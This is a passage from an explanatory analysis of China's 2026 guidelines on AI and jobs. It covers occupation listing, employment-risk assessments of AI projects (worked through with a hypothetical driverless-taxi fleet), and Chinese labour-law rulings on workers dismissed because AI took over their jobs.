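
These are large sums, but they are only loosely tied to employment. Under the Chinese text, the funds are to support AI firms "on market terms" (按照市场化方式), so fund managers will presumably choose companies by expected profit. The guidelines attach no hiring condition to the money and reserve none of it for firms that employ many people. An AI start-up may spend much of the investment it receives on computing power and a few senior engineers, and investors often like such firms because they can grow without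 a large payroll.

The special loans in task 1 are more closely tied to jobs, since they are for firms that keep or add staff. The General Office tells officials to include qualifying "AI-native" firms, which are built around AI from the start, and "little giants", the government's term for selected small firms with a strong speciality. But a bank normally wants revenue or collateral, which a young AI firm may not have. The guidelines set no total for this lending.

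Task 3 covers the incubation of start-ups based on research results, local industries, vocational skills or everyday needs. The last two kinds look the most useful for ordinary workers. An experienced repairer or care worker could start such a business with little capital, and it would probably hire people as it grew.

### How an occupation becomes official

In task 4, the General Office calls for new AI occupations, standards for them, and more demand for existing ones such as AI engineer and AI trainer. The reasoning is that colleges can train people for an official occupation and employers can recruit for it, which should bring more people into the field and make them easier to hire.

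Since 2019, the human resources ministry has run a regular system for adding occupations, which begins with a public call for proposals. On a proposal form from Shenzhen, applicants state how many people in China already do the work, where they are, what they earn, and how supply compared with demand over the past year. Experts review the proposals, and the ministry consults other central departments in writing, then publishes a list for comment, according to 吴 (2026), in *12个新职业向社会公示，AI、低空经济等催生哪些新岗位？*. Occupations that get through enter the national occupational classification. The ministry then draws up a national standard setting out the tasks, knowledge and skill levels, and approved bodies test people against it.

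The latest round of new occupations took about a year. The ministry called for proposals in September 2025 and put 12 occupations out for comment until 17 July 2026, 张 reported in *12个新职业向社会公示* (2026). On 9 September it listed 11 occupations and 23 narrower specialities. They included developers of AI agents and, according to Xinhua's *China recognizes 11 new occupations as new industries create fresh roles* (2026), embodied intelligence robot technicians.

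The ministry has listed 121 new occupations in eight batches since 2019, and 48% of them are digital, according to *11个新职业发布 开辟就业新空间* (张 and 王, 2026). It listed 72 of them in the five years to 2025, including more than 20 directly linked to AI. An official told a news conference that the ministry plans to write or revise over 200 national standards by 2030, Science and Technology Daily reported on 10 October.

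The AI trainer occupation shows how long the later stages can take. The ministry listed it in 2020, and one professor told Xinhua Daily that the entry requirement then was being able to use a mouse and sit still. The national standard followed in late 2021. Trainers now label data, test models, correct their answers and adapt them to a particular business. In Shanghai, people aged 16 or over who meet the standard's entry conditions can take tests at levels 5 (the lowest), 4 and 3, according to 上海市人工智能行业协会's *关于开展2026年上海市人工智能训练师项目社会化职业技能等级认定有关操作事项的通知*, a notice from the city's AI industry association. Guangdong's human resources department has written a course package that training providers follow for government-subsidized courses in the subject. An Shenguo, a blogger on Huxiu, puts local subsidies for AI training at up to 8,000 yuan.

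Xuhui's AI trainer programme, which began in October 2024, had trained people 8,935 times and issued 5,193 certificates two years later. It had also supplied just over 1,600 workers to leading AI companies, about 63% of them from central and western China. Many people on these courses already have jobs and want to keep up, so the gap between certificates and placements is not a failure rate. Still, 1,600 workers in two years is modest for a district with around 1,500 AI companies.

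### Does listing an occupation create jobs?

Listing an occupation mostly names jobs that already exist. Wang Xiaojun, a deputy director in the ministry's vocational skills department, explained that the officially recognised occupations were not newly created, and that each already had a workforce of some size but was missing from the classification, 吴 reports. The proposal form also requires a national headcount, which nobody could provide for a job that didn't exist. The labour economist Li Chang'an similarly said on China Central Television in September that employers have already been using these jobs for a while when they apply, and that teachers, textbooks and courses come afterwards.

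The title "AI trainer" can also cover very different work. The Xuzhou labeller who draws boxes for a few hundredths of a yuan prefers to be called one. So is a former customer-service agent at the online retailer JD.com, who answered customers for nearly ten years and now corrects the company's chatbot. In the agent's case, which Science and Technology Daily reported in September, JD.com kept an employee whose old work AI was taking over. But the company filled the new post from its existing staff, so it created no opening for anyone outside.

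The same article states, without giving a source, that each new occupation can bring jobs or higher incomes to several hundred thousand people. If "several hundred thousand" means 300,000, the 72 new occupations of the last five-year plan would account for 21.6 million people, or about a third of the 62 million urban jobs that China added in those years. Even if that many people work in these occupations, a large share were doing so before the ministry listed them.

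Listing an occupation may still help a little. Li thinks recognition of the "elderly-care service worker" in 2025 made the career clearer and attracted more young people. Xuhui's programme placed a chemical engineering graduate from Yunnan, who had been unable to find a job, in a post cleaning chemistry data for a laboratory AI model at 13,000 yuan a month. That vacancy already existed, but without the course it might have stayed empty for longer or gone to someone else. Listing an occupation therefore mainly affects the supply of workers and does little where employers have no vacancies.

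A certificate also doesn't guarantee a job. Wang Li, who teaches a heavily oversubscribed AI trainer course at Shanghai's trade-union night school, told the newspaper Laodong Bao that the certificate proves someone has studied, but that their competitiveness depends on using the skills at work. Wang also expects AI training to become part of ordinary jobs in hotels, media and manufacturing. If so, the number of people with the title will be an even less reliable measure of the number of jobs.

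A better test would compare how employment changed in an occupation after it was listed with how it changed in similar work that was not listed. The ministry could start with the headcounts it collects in the proposals.

### Human–machine work in older industries

Task 5 covers the sectors where most Chinese people work. In industry and farming, officials are to promote people working alongside machines. In services, the General Office wants business services such as design and testing to become more specialised, and consumer services to become more varied and convenient. AI would then help workers do more or better work, customers would buy more of it, and firms would need people to provide it.

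Companies have given some hopeful examples. JD.com says it has moved several thousand customer-service staff into upgraded posts over about two years. The supermarket chain Wumart expects to add 4,000–6,000 jobs as it shifts staff towards skilled service work, and several hundred employees at the solar manufacturer LONGi have moved into better posts, according to Science and Technology Daily. These figures don't include how many posts disappeared or how many people the companies would otherwise have hired. JD.com's transfers are good for the staff who moved, but the company could still employ fewer customer-service workers in future.

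Among tasks 1 to 5, services are the most promising source of large numbers of jobs. Retail spending on services grew by an average of 10.4% a year from 2022 to 2025, according to People's Daily, and services account for 60% of the occupations listed since 2019. Much of this growth has little to do with AI, though. Growth in jobs such as elder care, meal delivery and winter tourism depends more on household incomes than on human–machine collaboration.

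### What the labour-shortage ratios show

Officials and state media often respond to worries about AI by citing figures on labour shortages. In March 2026 People's Daily reported 3.5 openings for every AI specialist, 5.1 for every new-energy engineer and 5.2 for every robotics specialist, and attributed the figures only to "some market data".

A ratio of 3.5 openings to each candidate suggests that employers are struggling to fill certain posts. It does not show how many posts there are, and could mean 3,500 openings for 1,000 people. The openings counted may also include repeated advertisements for the same vacancy. The people in short supply are specialists, and employers can be short of robotics engineers in the same year that they cut junior office posts. The ratio therefore does not show whether a dismissed call-centre worker or a new graduate could fill any of the openings.

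A higher estimate is that China is short of over five million AI professionals, with ten openings for each qualified person. A November 2025 article in the Communist Party newspaper Study Times, translated by Geopolitechs, credits the estimate to the human resources ministry, which published it in 2020, well before ChatGPT. A shortage of that size and ratio implies about 560,000 AI professionals and 5.6 million openings. Dividing the core AI industry's 1.2 trillion yuan among 5.6 million posts would give each about 215,000 yuan and leave nothing for chips, electricity or other staff. Other industries hire AI specialists too, but the estimate still looks far too high. It is also hard to reconcile with the ShanghaiTech finding that hiring of algorithm specialists has shrunk.

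### Whether the new jobs reach those who lost the old ones

Even if AI created as many jobs as it destroyed, the new jobs might go to different people. Shen Wei, an associate professor at Central China Normal University, described this problem in a November commentary on the guidelines in China Youth Daily. New jobs may be in other regions and industries, need other skills, and appear only after the old ones have gone. Some workers would then lose their jobs or take a pay cut even if total employment stayed the same.

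Task 1 is meant to address where jobs are located by bringing AI work to central and western China. Deng Zhongqi, Cheng Xiang and Zhang Yu found in a 2022 study that new occupations were concentrated in five big cities, Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen, Guangzhou and Chengdu, of which only Chengdu is inland. Task 1 is a weak solution for anyone who can't move, because the main work that the guidelines propose to send to smaller places is basic labelling.

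On skills, the General Office relies on training and help with changing jobs. Shen adds the sensible condition that people move into work close to what they already know, rather than all being expected to take up algorithm research. JD.com's customer-service agent is the kind of case Shen means. A large company can arrange such a move fairly easily, but a small firm that needs one fewer bookkeeper may have no other job to offer.

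Timing is the hardest part. According to Geopolitechs, experts affiliated with the human resources ministry accept that technology has historically destroyed jobs before creating new ones. They argue that AI may shorten the gap by helping new industries develop faster, and call the process "break first, then build". The Yicai editorial describes the idea behind the guidelines as the reverse, "build first, then break" (先立后破). The guidelines are closer to Yicai's version, because they tell officials to favour AI where workers are scarce or the job is dangerous and to be cautious in labour-intensive industries, which should allow more time for new jobs to appear.

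This would help if officials can influence how quickly AI is adopted, but firms make most of those decisions. A company can install an AI system in weeks, while the occupation of AI trainer took more than a year to go from being listed to having a national standard.

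## How would the employment-risk assessment of an AI project work?

For the employment-risk assessment, officials would estimate an AI project's effect on jobs as part of the reviews they already carry out. A firm that only buys AI software doesn't usually need official approval, so the assessment would miss much of the office work where hiring has fallen most. The General Office left ministries and provinces to write nearly all the procedure. By early December 2026, no province appeared to have published an assessment of an AI project.

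### The three sentences of task 7

In the first sentence of task 7, the General Office calls for a comprehensive assessment of AI's effects on employment and for steering "innovation resources" towards uses that could create many jobs. It doesn't define these resources, but they presumably include research grants, subsidised computing power and places in pilot schemes.

The second sentence gives a firm instruction for scenario projects in "market access" fields that may cause a relatively large (较大) shock to employment. It also requires the "relevant departments" to coordinate help for workers who have to change jobs. The third sentence gives a looser instruction for all other fields.

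The government, not the company, has that duty to help. *Two Sessions delegate proposes AI employment impact assessments*, a report by the news service Policycn, describes an earlier, stronger proposal from Ma Yide, a law dean and deputy to the National People's Congress. Ma wanted a system modelled on environmental review, in which a company whose project destroyed more jobs than it created would have to pay for retraining and placement. The General Office adopted the idea of an assessment but not the requirement that companies pay.

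Officials can't tell whether a project may cause a large shock to employment until somebody has made a rough estimate, so they need a way to screen projects first. China's environmental reviews use a catalogue that sorts types of project by the harm they are likely to do, but no similar catalogue exists for jobs. 祝's report on the NDRC's promised guide to application scenarios does not mention employment as one of the guide's criteria.

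The General Office asked for an assessment of job risks "at the same time" (同步) as a project's review and did not make approval depend on the result. The Chinese word for the review is 评审, which usually means an evaluation by experts, as of a bid or a grant application, while the ordinary word for official approval is 审批. When Zhang and Fan wrote that officials must assess job risks "before approving" a project, they made the assessment sound more binding than it is. Zhang Ying nevertheless thinks that, because the assessment is part of the review, it could become a real checkpoint once detailed rules exist.

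### What counts as "market access"?

The General Office did not define "market access" (市场准入) in the guidelines, so the reach of its one firm instruction is uncertain.

In Chinese policy, "negative list" usually refers to a national list of restricted businesses. 国家发展改革委 (2025), a question-and-answer document from the NDRC, explains that the list covers every field in which the state forbids investment or requires a permit. Anyone may enter a field that is not on it. The 2025 edition has 106 items, down from 117 in 2022.

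If this is the meaning, the coverage is rather odd. Under the list, *市场准入负面清单（2025年版）* (2025), taxi operators need a permit, and so do road hauliers, except for ordinary freight in vehicles of up to 4.5 tonnes. A fleet of driverless taxis or heavy lorries would therefore fall in a market-access field, while small driverless vans might not, although both replace drivers.

The list also covers only entry into a business. The official notes, 国家发展改革委、商务部、市场监管总局's *《市场准入负面清单（2025年版）》有关情况的说明* (2025), exclude from it rules for managing firms that have already entered. A bank needs a licence to open, for example, but it does not apply for a new one when it gives half of its back-office work to AI.

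Another reading is based on the term "application-scenario project". In November 2025 the General Office issued a separate guideline on scenarios. Xinhua's *China unveils guideline to accelerate creation of scenarios for new tech, products* (2025) describes scenarios as specific situations for testing new technologies, products and business models. A city or state-owned firm offers a setting, such as a port or a hospital, and companies propose ways to use their technology there. The term 评审 normally means choosing among such proposals. More than 100 cities and industrial parks have published scenario policies or lists, according to *以场景之势 聚创新之力* (2026), a report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute.

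The government has also linked scenarios to market access before. In *关于完善市场准入制度的意见* (2024), the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council listed AI among the new fields in which officials should open up scenarios and make entry more efficient. Xinhua's *China promises greater market openness in emerging industries* (2024) reported that an NDRC deputy director then promised pilot programmes and special measures to ease access. "Projects in market-access fields" could therefore mean projects in those pilots.

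The choice between the two readings affects what officials can do with a bad result. The 2024 opinion forbids officials to add entry conditions without authority. A ministry that wants a new condition must assess the need for it and then seek a change in the law or rules. China's Administrative Licensing Law also bars ordinary policy documents from creating licences. An official therefore couldn't refuse a permit just because of a bad job forecast, unless the industry's existing rules already gave officials some discretion.

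Officials grant subsidies and places on a city's scenario list at their discretion, so they can easily withhold them. If the assessment applies to the selection of scenarios, it could have more force, though only over companies that want something from the government. The ministries could clarify where the assessment applies by publishing a list of the reviews that must include one.

### Earlier assessments

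The first sentence of task 7 closely follows the wording of the AI Plus initiative of August 2025. In October 2025 the Party's Central Committee also asked for better assessments of the impact on employment. National Business Daily reported that in July 2026 the human resources ministry, the NDRC and two other agencies were still calling for faster work on a system to assess AI's effect on jobs, so the system evidently did not exist yet.

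Hunan province was early to copy the language. Its provincial government published *The Implementation Plan for Implementing the State Council's "Artificial Intelligence+" Action* on 27 October 2025. According to Geopolitechs, the plan emphasised assessing the employment risks of AI and explicitly aimed to reduce the impact on jobs. It also set 2027 targets of an AI industry worth over 120 billion yuan and about 200 typical application scenarios, but no comparable target for assessments of AI projects.

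A People's Daily commentary, *将“就业友好”融入发展过程* (2026), reports that Hunan has since set a target for a different kind of check, at least 500 reviews a year of whether policies are consistent with the province's employment goals. That is about two every working day, so many are probably short. Because the reviews cover policies, they also won't show how a particular project will affect jobs. For example, a review of an industrial subsidy policy won't show how many people a particular warehouse will employ after it automates.

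Tiantai, a county in Zhejiang province, has a mechanism closer to what task 7 calls for. According to the same commentary, it assesses how major projects affect employment, using a project's "job content" (含岗量) as a yardstick. Job content is a sensible way to compare two factories competing for the same land, but it could mislead officials assessing AI projects. For example, a new automated plant may bring 300 jobs to the county and take 1,000 from older plants nearby. Officials would also have to count the jobs lost outside the project.

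China's social-stability risk assessments are an older precedent. Under interim measures that the NDRC issued in 2012, the developer of a major construction or other fixed-asset project has to study how local people might react to it, for instance over land or pollution. A body chosen by the local government or another authority then rates the risk as high, medium or low. The NDRC was not to approve a project rated high or medium risk.

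Task 7 sets no such grades or consequences, but its assessments would share a weakness of the stricter system. In that system, the local government often wants the project and also chooses the assessor. If a medium rating stops a project, everyone involved in it has a reason to rate the risk as low. Chinese scholars have long complained that the assessment can become a formality.

### A hypothetical case: 1,000 driverless taxis

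Suppose a company asks a Chinese city for permission to run 1,000 driverless taxis. About 10,000 people there drive taxis or ride-hailing cars full time. The city and its figures are invented, except for one staffing ratio.

The city's transport department would presumably lead the review, because it handles taxi permits. Its staff know about road safety but probably much less about the labour market, so they would need help from the human resources bureau. The guidelines don't specify which of the two would carry out the assessment, or whether the company would supply the forecast. The company has the best information on how many cars each employee can supervise, but it also has the strongest incentive to make the forecast optimistic.

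Officials would first decide whether the shock could be "relatively large". This project would meet a threshold of 1,000 jobs but probably not one of 20% of the occupation, and the General Office set neither. A company could also stay below a fixed number by applying for 200 cars at a time, unless the city added the applications together.

The next step is the count. Suppose each car runs two shifts a day and does the work of two drivers. Suppose also that a fifth of its trips are ones people would not otherwise have taken by taxi, perhaps because the fares are lower, and that the rest come from existing drivers.

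The number of new jobs depends mostly on the number of remote operators, who watch the cars from a control room and help when one gets stuck. In 2023, trial guidance from the Ministry of Transport called for at least one remote operator for every three fully driverless taxis. The second column of the table shows what would happen if one person could later supervise 20 cars.

| Hypothetical full-time jobs | One operator per 3 cars | One operator per 20 cars |
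|---|---|---|
| Driving work done by the new taxis | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Of which new trips | 400 | 400 |
| **Gross loss of driving work** | **1,600** | **1,600** |
| Remote operators, two shifts | 668 | 100 |
| Cleaning, charging and repair | 132 | 132 |
| **Net loss** | **800** | **1,368** |

The gross figure measures how much work existing drivers lose, so it is the better guide to how many people may need help. The net figure is the relevant one for total employment in the city. An assessment that gave only the net figure would leave out half of the lost driving work in the first column, even though a 50-year-old driver might not get one of the control-room jobs.

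The gross loss might be spread across the city's 10,000 drivers, who could all keep driving but take about 16% fewer fares, rather than put 1,600 people out of work. Many ride-hailing drivers have no employment contract, so an official who counted only formal employees might report a gain of 800 jobs. The guidelines give no method for counting lost hours or income, although that is the most likely harm to these drivers.

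The result also depends on the area the assessment covers. With one operator per three cars, putting the control room in another city would raise the local net loss to 1,468 jobs, while the national net loss would stay at 800. The people who build the cars or label their data may work in other places too. A city would care most about its own residents, but an assessment for national policy should include all these jobs.

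If the officials conclude that the result is bad, task 7 requires the relevant departments to arrange help for the affected workers. The General Office specified no other consequence. The city might also introduce the cars over two years. If about 800 drivers left the trade each year anyway, nobody would have to be forced out of work, but newcomers would find very few openings. Or the city could ask the company to offer its control-room jobs to local drivers first.

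The power to refuse a project would have to come from other rules. Chinese cities already have such powers over taxis, because they manage the number of taxis on their streets and driverless services need the consent of local authorities. A city could, for example, allow 300 driverless taxis instead of 1,000. In an industry where every qualified applicant is entitled to a permit, an assessment that found the same risk to jobs might have no effect.

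The guidelines don't require officials to publish the assessment or consult the drivers, and they create no right of appeal. A company that failed to get a permit could seek administrative review or sue under the ordinary rules. Drivers would have a harder time contesting the outcome. The Administrative Licensing Law lets people request a hearing when a permit directly affects their major interests, and drivers could try to argue that this one does. But Chinese courts don't generally hear challenges to the preparatory steps behind an official decision, and an employment-risk assessment would probably count as a preparatory step.

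### Is it worth assessing projects in advance?

The most serious weakness is coverage, because an assessment that relies on companies to come forward will miss job cuts they don't report. An insurance company can buy an AI system for handling claims, stop replacing the staff who leave and never submit a project. Zhang Ying gives the example of ten people's work that three can do with AI, where the job still exists but seven people are no longer needed. A company that expects an honest forecast to cause it trouble may also describe its plan as an ordinary reorganisation.

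It makes more sense to keep the assessment for large, visible projects and to use surveys and advance notice to workers for the rest. If the assessment covered every software purchase, officials would have to look at millions of small decisions, most of which eliminate no jobs, and companies could still evade the rule by adding AI to software they already had.

The second problem is that officials are under pressure to approve AI projects. *重庆市加快场景培育和开放推动新场景大规模应用行动方案* (2026), Chongqing's plan for application scenarios, sets targets of creating 20 major scenarios and opening more than 2,000 opportunities to companies each year. Zhejiang's plan, *浙江省加快新场景建设应用 推动科技和产业高质量发展行动方案（2026-2027年）*, links its new scenarios to more than 300 billion yuan of investment. Finding that a project would put 1,600 drivers out of work makes these targets harder to reach, so officials have a reason to find a small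 net gain in jobs instead.

An outside assessor would help only if someone other than the department promoting the project chose the assessor. Publishing the assumptions would probably help more, because affected workers could check some of them. Taxi drivers, for example, could tell whether a forecast is right to assume that drivers in their city work eight hours a day rather than twelve, even if they couldn't check the model itself.

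A precise forecast of how a single project would affect jobs would deserve little trust. In the taxi example, changing only the number of cars per operator raises the net loss by about 70%. Employers probably misjudge AI's effect on jobs too, if the ShanghaiTech team is right about the hiring cuts of 2025. Gong Piming, a researcher at an NDRC think tank, wrote in a November 2025 article translated by Geopolitechs that China's systems for assessing and monitoring this effect were still weak.

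A rough forecast can still be useful. JD.com plans to train 700,000 front-line workers for a future in which robots do much of the delivery work. Zhang Ying cites an estimate that robot maintenance will provide only about 10,000 jobs, or one for every 70 of those workers. Even if there were five times as many jobs, most of the workers would need some other kind of work.

A professor at Renmin University, writing in China Education Daily (*有效减缓人工智能应用就业替代影响*, 2026), argues that early assessment gives companies and workers time to respond, especially when a large group is at risk. This seems right for projects like the taxi fleet, where the city has most of its bargaining power before it grants permission and can ask for a slower start or jobs for local drivers. Such requests are much harder to make once the cars are running, because passengers are used to the fares and the company has spent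 its money.

The city could also approve the cars in batches and compare the forecast with drivers' actual hours and earnings before approving the next batch. If the first 200 cars took twice as many fares from drivers as expected, officials would know before approving the other 800.

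## Can a Chinese employer lawfully dismiss someone because AI does the job?

A Chinese employer usually can't dismiss someone without their agreement if the only reason is that AI does the job. Courts in Hangzhou and Guangzhou and an arbitration panel in Beijing have ruled that a company can't treat its choice to automate a job as grounds for dismissal. The company can still negotiate an exit, let a fixed-term contract run out or, if enough people are leaving, use the procedure for mass layoffs. These rules come from the Labour Contract Law, which, unlike the October guidelines, binds employers.

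### The grounds for dismissal

The Labour Contract Law, which took effect in 2008 and was amended in 2012, does not mention AI. It lets an employer end a contract without the worker's consent only on listed grounds (Chinese text in *Labor Contract Law of the People's Republic of China*, a copy kept by the CECC, a US congressional commission). Some grounds, such as serious misconduct (Article 39), have nothing to do with technology. Employers who replace people with AI have tended to rely on the third ground in Article 40, a "major change in objective circumstances".

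To use this ground, an employer must show that a major change in the circumstances on which the contract was based has made it impossible to perform. It must then consult the worker about changing the contract, for instance by a move to another post. It can dismiss the worker only if the two sides fail to agree, and must give 30 days' written notice or an extra month's pay.

Article 41 covers mass layoffs, meaning at least 20 people, or fewer if they make up at least 10% of the workforce. The English translation in China Justice Observer's *Labor Contract Law of China (2012)* (2012) has "more than 20 persons", but the Chinese phrase includes 20. One of the four grounds for them is that the company has changed its product, made a "major technological innovation" (重大技术革新) or adopted a new way of operating, and still needs to cut staff after changing employees' contracts.

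The company must explain the situation to the trade union or all its staff 30 days ahead, listen to their views and report its plan to the labour authorities. It must give priority to keeping staff who have long or open-ended contracts, and those who are their family's only earner and have children or elderly relatives to support. If it hires again within six months, it must tell the people it laid off and prefer them to other applicants on equal terms.

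Article 42 protects some workers from dismissal on either basis. They include pregnant women and new mothers, people on statutory sick leave, and anyone with 15 years' unbroken service who is less than five years from retirement.

### What a dismissal costs

Economic compensation, the statutory severance under Article 47, is one month's wage for each year of service. A remaining period of six months or more counts as a full year, and a shorter one adds half a month's wage. The wage used is the worker's average monthly wage over the previous 12 months.

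After an unlawful dismissal, the worker can demand the job back under Article 48. If the worker doesn't want it, or a return is no longer possible, Article 87 requires the employer to pay twice the economic compensation.

Suppose a bookkeeper who earns 10,000 yuan a month loses the job after four years and seven months. The seven months count as a full year, so the basic compensation is five months' wages, or 50,000 yuan.

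| How the job ends | What the employer owes |
|---|---|
| Lawful dismissal under Article 40, with 30 days' notice | 50,000 yuan |
| Lawful dismissal under Article 40, without notice | 60,000 yuan |
| Lawful mass layoff under Article 41 | 50,000 yuan |
| Unlawful dismissal | 100,000 yuan, or the job back |

The 100,000 yuan replaces the 50,000, so if the company paid 50,000 yuan when it dismissed the bookkeeper, it owes another 50,000.

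Severance is capped for people who earn more than three times the local average wage. If that average is 10,000 yuan a month, someone earning 50,000 gets severance based on a monthly wage of 30,000 and at most 12 years of service. After 15 years, this person would receive 360,000 yuan instead of 750,000. The 12-year limit doesn't apply to the bookkeeper.

Unlawfully dismissing staff who have not been there long therefore costs an employer fairly little. The extra 50,000 yuan in the bookkeeper's case equals five months' wages, which a company could soon recover if the AI system costs little to run. A worker's demand to return to work is a bigger threat to the employer, but it may be hard to enforce if the worker's department has closed.

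### Zhou's case in Hangzhou

Zhou joined a technology company in Hangzhou in November 2022 as a quality assurance supervisor, on 25,000 yuan a month. He checked the output of large language models by matching users' questions with the models and filtering out content that was illegal or violated privacy, according to Xinhua's account of the court file, *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case*, carried by the city's English-language website, eHangzhou. The models then took over the checking. The company offered Zhou a lower-level post at 15,000 yuan a month, and when he refused, it ended his contract. China Youth Daily reported that he was dismissed in January 2025, at the age of 35.

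Accounts differ on the reason the company gave for dismissing Zhou. Xinhua reported that it cited restructuring and reduced staffing needs. The American broadcaster NPR reported in *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (Michigan Public) that the company also cited AI's disruptive effect on the role. According to Sixth Tone's *AI Took His Job. A Chinese Court Awarded Him $38,000*, Zhou learned only during arbitration that the company thought AI had made his work redundant.

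Labour disputes in China must go through arbitration before they reach a court. Zhou asked the arbitration panel for more compensation, and it found the dismissal unlawful. The company sued in August 2025. Caixin's *Chinese Courts Rule Companies Cannot Fire Workers Simply to Replace Them* (2026) names Yuhang District Court as the court of first instance. The company lost there, appealed to the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court and lost again.

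The intermediate court held that the company's grounds did not amount to a major change in objective circumstances, which typically means something like a relocation or a merger. The company also had not shown that the contract had become impossible to perform. According to Sixth Tone, the presiding judge, Shi Guoqiang, found that the real reason was AI's cost advantage and contrasted this with reasons such as cutting back the business or reducing losses.

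The company's offer of another post didn't make the dismissal lawful, because the court considered the 40% pay cut unreasonable. If the post had paid 24,000 yuan, the company would have had a much stronger case on consultation, but it would still have had to prove a major change.

"Labour law allows employers to undertake technological changes and upgrade their operations," the court wrote (translated in *China wants AI to flourish, but not at the expense of jobs*, a 2026 New York Times article in The Star). It added that employers must also take account of workers' rights, and suggested that companies retrain people or move them to other posts on reasonable terms.

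### How much did Zhou get, and when?

Xinhua reported that the company offered Zhou 311,695 yuan when it ended his contract. The court ordered it to pay 261,695 yuan, according to *杭州某公司以AI为由裁员被判赔26万* (2026), a short news item from Sina (新浪网), which is consistent with the "more than 260,000" in most other reports. If both figures are accurate, Zhou pursued the case for more than a year and won less than he had turned down.

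Neither report explains the difference, which is exactly 50,000 yuan, or two months of Zhou's salary. The company may already have paid that much, leaving the court to order the rest, or Xinhua may have mistaken Zhou's claim for the company's offer. The 261,695 yuan is the safer figure for what Zhou won in court.

The award is also larger than the basic formula would produce. For a little over two years' service at 25,000 yuan a month, economic compensation is 62,500 yuan, and double that is 125,000. Sixth Tone reports that the award covered "related losses" as well as compensation for the dismissal, which may account for the difference.

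The Hangzhou court published the case on 28 April 2026, in a set of examples timed for International Workers' Day. Most foreign coverage came in May, including a Bloomberg report that Fortune (2026) carried on the 3rd, so people often date the ruling to that month. There doesn't seem to have been a separate ruling in May. The next ruling to attract attention came from Guangzhou in mid-June.

### Cases from Beijing and Guangzhou

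The Beijing case is older than Zhou's, and its facts gave the employer a better argument. Liu began collecting map data by hand for a technology company in July 2009, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). In early 2024 the company switched to AI-led automated collection and closed Liu's department. At the end of the year it dismissed him, citing a major change in objective circumstances.

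Liu went to arbitration and won. The city's human resources bureau published the decision on 26 December 2025, and Beijing Daily reported the panel's reasoning. The panel applied a definition of "major change" from Beijing's high court and arbitration commission. The change must be one that neither side could have foreseen when they signed the contract, and it must make the main terms impossible to perform or performance grossly unfair, for instance because the cost has become too high. Typical examples are natural disasters, and relocations or shutdowns that follow a change in law or policy. The panel decided that the company had adopted AI voluntarily to stay competitive and was passing an ordinary business risk on to Liu.

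Beijing Daily did not report how much Liu received. With more than 15 years' service, he would have been due about 31 months' wages under the doubling rule if he earned less than the cap.

A company in Guangzhou dismissed a graphic designer named Wei after more than three years, when it brought in AI drawing tools and abolished his post. The company paid him about 33,000 yuan in economic compensation and 8,000 yuan in place of notice, Workers' Daily reported. An arbitration panel found nothing unlawful in the dismissal, but Nansha District Court then ruled for Wei and awarded him about 35,000 yuan more, roughly doubling his economic compensation. The Guangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the award.

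The company had created new posts for designers who could run a whole project, and claimed to have offered one to Wei orally. It couldn't prove the offer, and the claim hurt its case by helping to show that it still needed designers. Wei said he would have accepted such a post, according to China Youth Daily. The company had also given him no training in working with AI.

Wei's case may not have been new when Southern Metropolis Daily reported in June that the court had made the details public. In May, *Chinese courts rule AI-driven layoffs and pay cuts illegal* (Wang, 2026) had already described a 2024 dispute in which the same court ruled for a graphic designer who had lost his job to AI. The two accounts match closely enough that they probably concern the same person. If so, the well-known rulings come from three disputes, a small base for claims about how Chinese courts treat AI.

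### Is adopting AI a choice or a change in circumstances?

The rulings depend on the idea that a major change must come from outside the company's control. This sensibly stops employers from creating their own excuses for dismissal, but the courts' examples don't fit it very well. The former labour ministry's list of changed circumstances includes relocation, asset transfers, restructuring and new business models, according to CBL Translations, a legal translation firm. Companies usually choose to do these things, so it isn't obvious why an employer could cite a move to a cheaper city but not the adoption of cheaper software.

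Beijing's definition is more consistent because its examples of relocation are ones that a change in law or policy forces on the company. The Hangzhou court referred to relocations and mergers without that limit, at least in Xinhua's account.

The structure of the law is a better argument for the rulings. The legislature put "major technological innovation" in Article 41, which requires a company to consult the union and report to the authorities. A company could avoid those duties if it could dismiss the same people one by one under Article 40. Chen Shiyuan, the judge in Wei's case, noted that the concept of objective circumstances excludes the situations listed for economic layoffs. Chen did not argue that AI belongs under Article 41, but the point supports that reading.

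Under this reading, a company with 500 staff could lay off 20 people because of AI but would have no equivalent way to dismiss just one. At a firm with ten staff, dismissing one person would meet the Article 41 threshold because that is 10% of the workforce.

Chen also did not rule out employers winning such cases. Chen told Workers' Daily that whether AI replacement is a major change "cannot be generalised" (不能一概而论). In Chen's view, it depends on whether AI has replaced a particular job in a particular industry to a degree that the employer could not resist, foresee or reasonably control. A court should also ask whether the job's function has permanently disappeared, and whether training or a transfer could preserve the contract.

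An employer might meet this test if nobody in its industry still paid people to do the work and it had offered the worker training and a comparable post. It would struggle to show that the change was unforeseeable, because anyone who signs a contract in 2026 knows that AI may take over office work. Liu's employer should have had a strong case on that point, since the contract dated from 2009, when few map companies expected AI to collect their data. The Beijing panel still ruled against the employer, and seems to have given more weight to the company's choice to automate than to whether the change was foreseeable.

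Lawyers disagree about whether the law needs to change. In a paper quoted by China Youth Daily, Yin Feiyang, a doctoral researcher at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, argues that the existing rules suit AI replacement poorly because it differs from the external shocks they were written for. Yin wants companies to be required to find new work for affected staff, and thinks regular training would prevent more disputes than negotiation over a new post. Hong Guibin, a Shanghai employment lawyer, told the newspaper that the law has no gap and that courts are working out how to apply it. Hong thinks they should examine why the job changed, whether all of the old work had gone, and what the employer did to help.

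### Lawful ways to cut the job

The simplest lawful route is to end the contract by agreement under Article 36. If the employer proposed the agreement, the worker is entitled to economic compensation, which for the bookkeeper is 50,000 yuan. The rulings improve the bookkeeper's bargaining position, because a bookkeeper who refuses to sign and is then dismissed could receive 100,000 yuan. Many such disputes should therefore settle between the two figures, with a discount for the time and uncertainty of a lawsuit.

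An employer can also let a fixed-term contract expire. If it chooses not to renew, it still owes economic compensation but does not have to prove a major change. This works mainly with newer staff, because a worker who has completed two fixed-term contracts in a row, or ten years' service, can normally insist on an open-ended contract at renewal. Part-time workers have much less protection, since Article 71 lets either side end the arrangement at any time without compensation.

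If AI changes a job so much that the worker can't do it, the employer may be able to use another part of Article 40, the one that covers incompetence. The employer must first train the worker or move them to another post, and can dismiss them only if they still can't do the work. This wouldn't have helped the employer in Zhou's case, as nobody suggested that he did his job badly.

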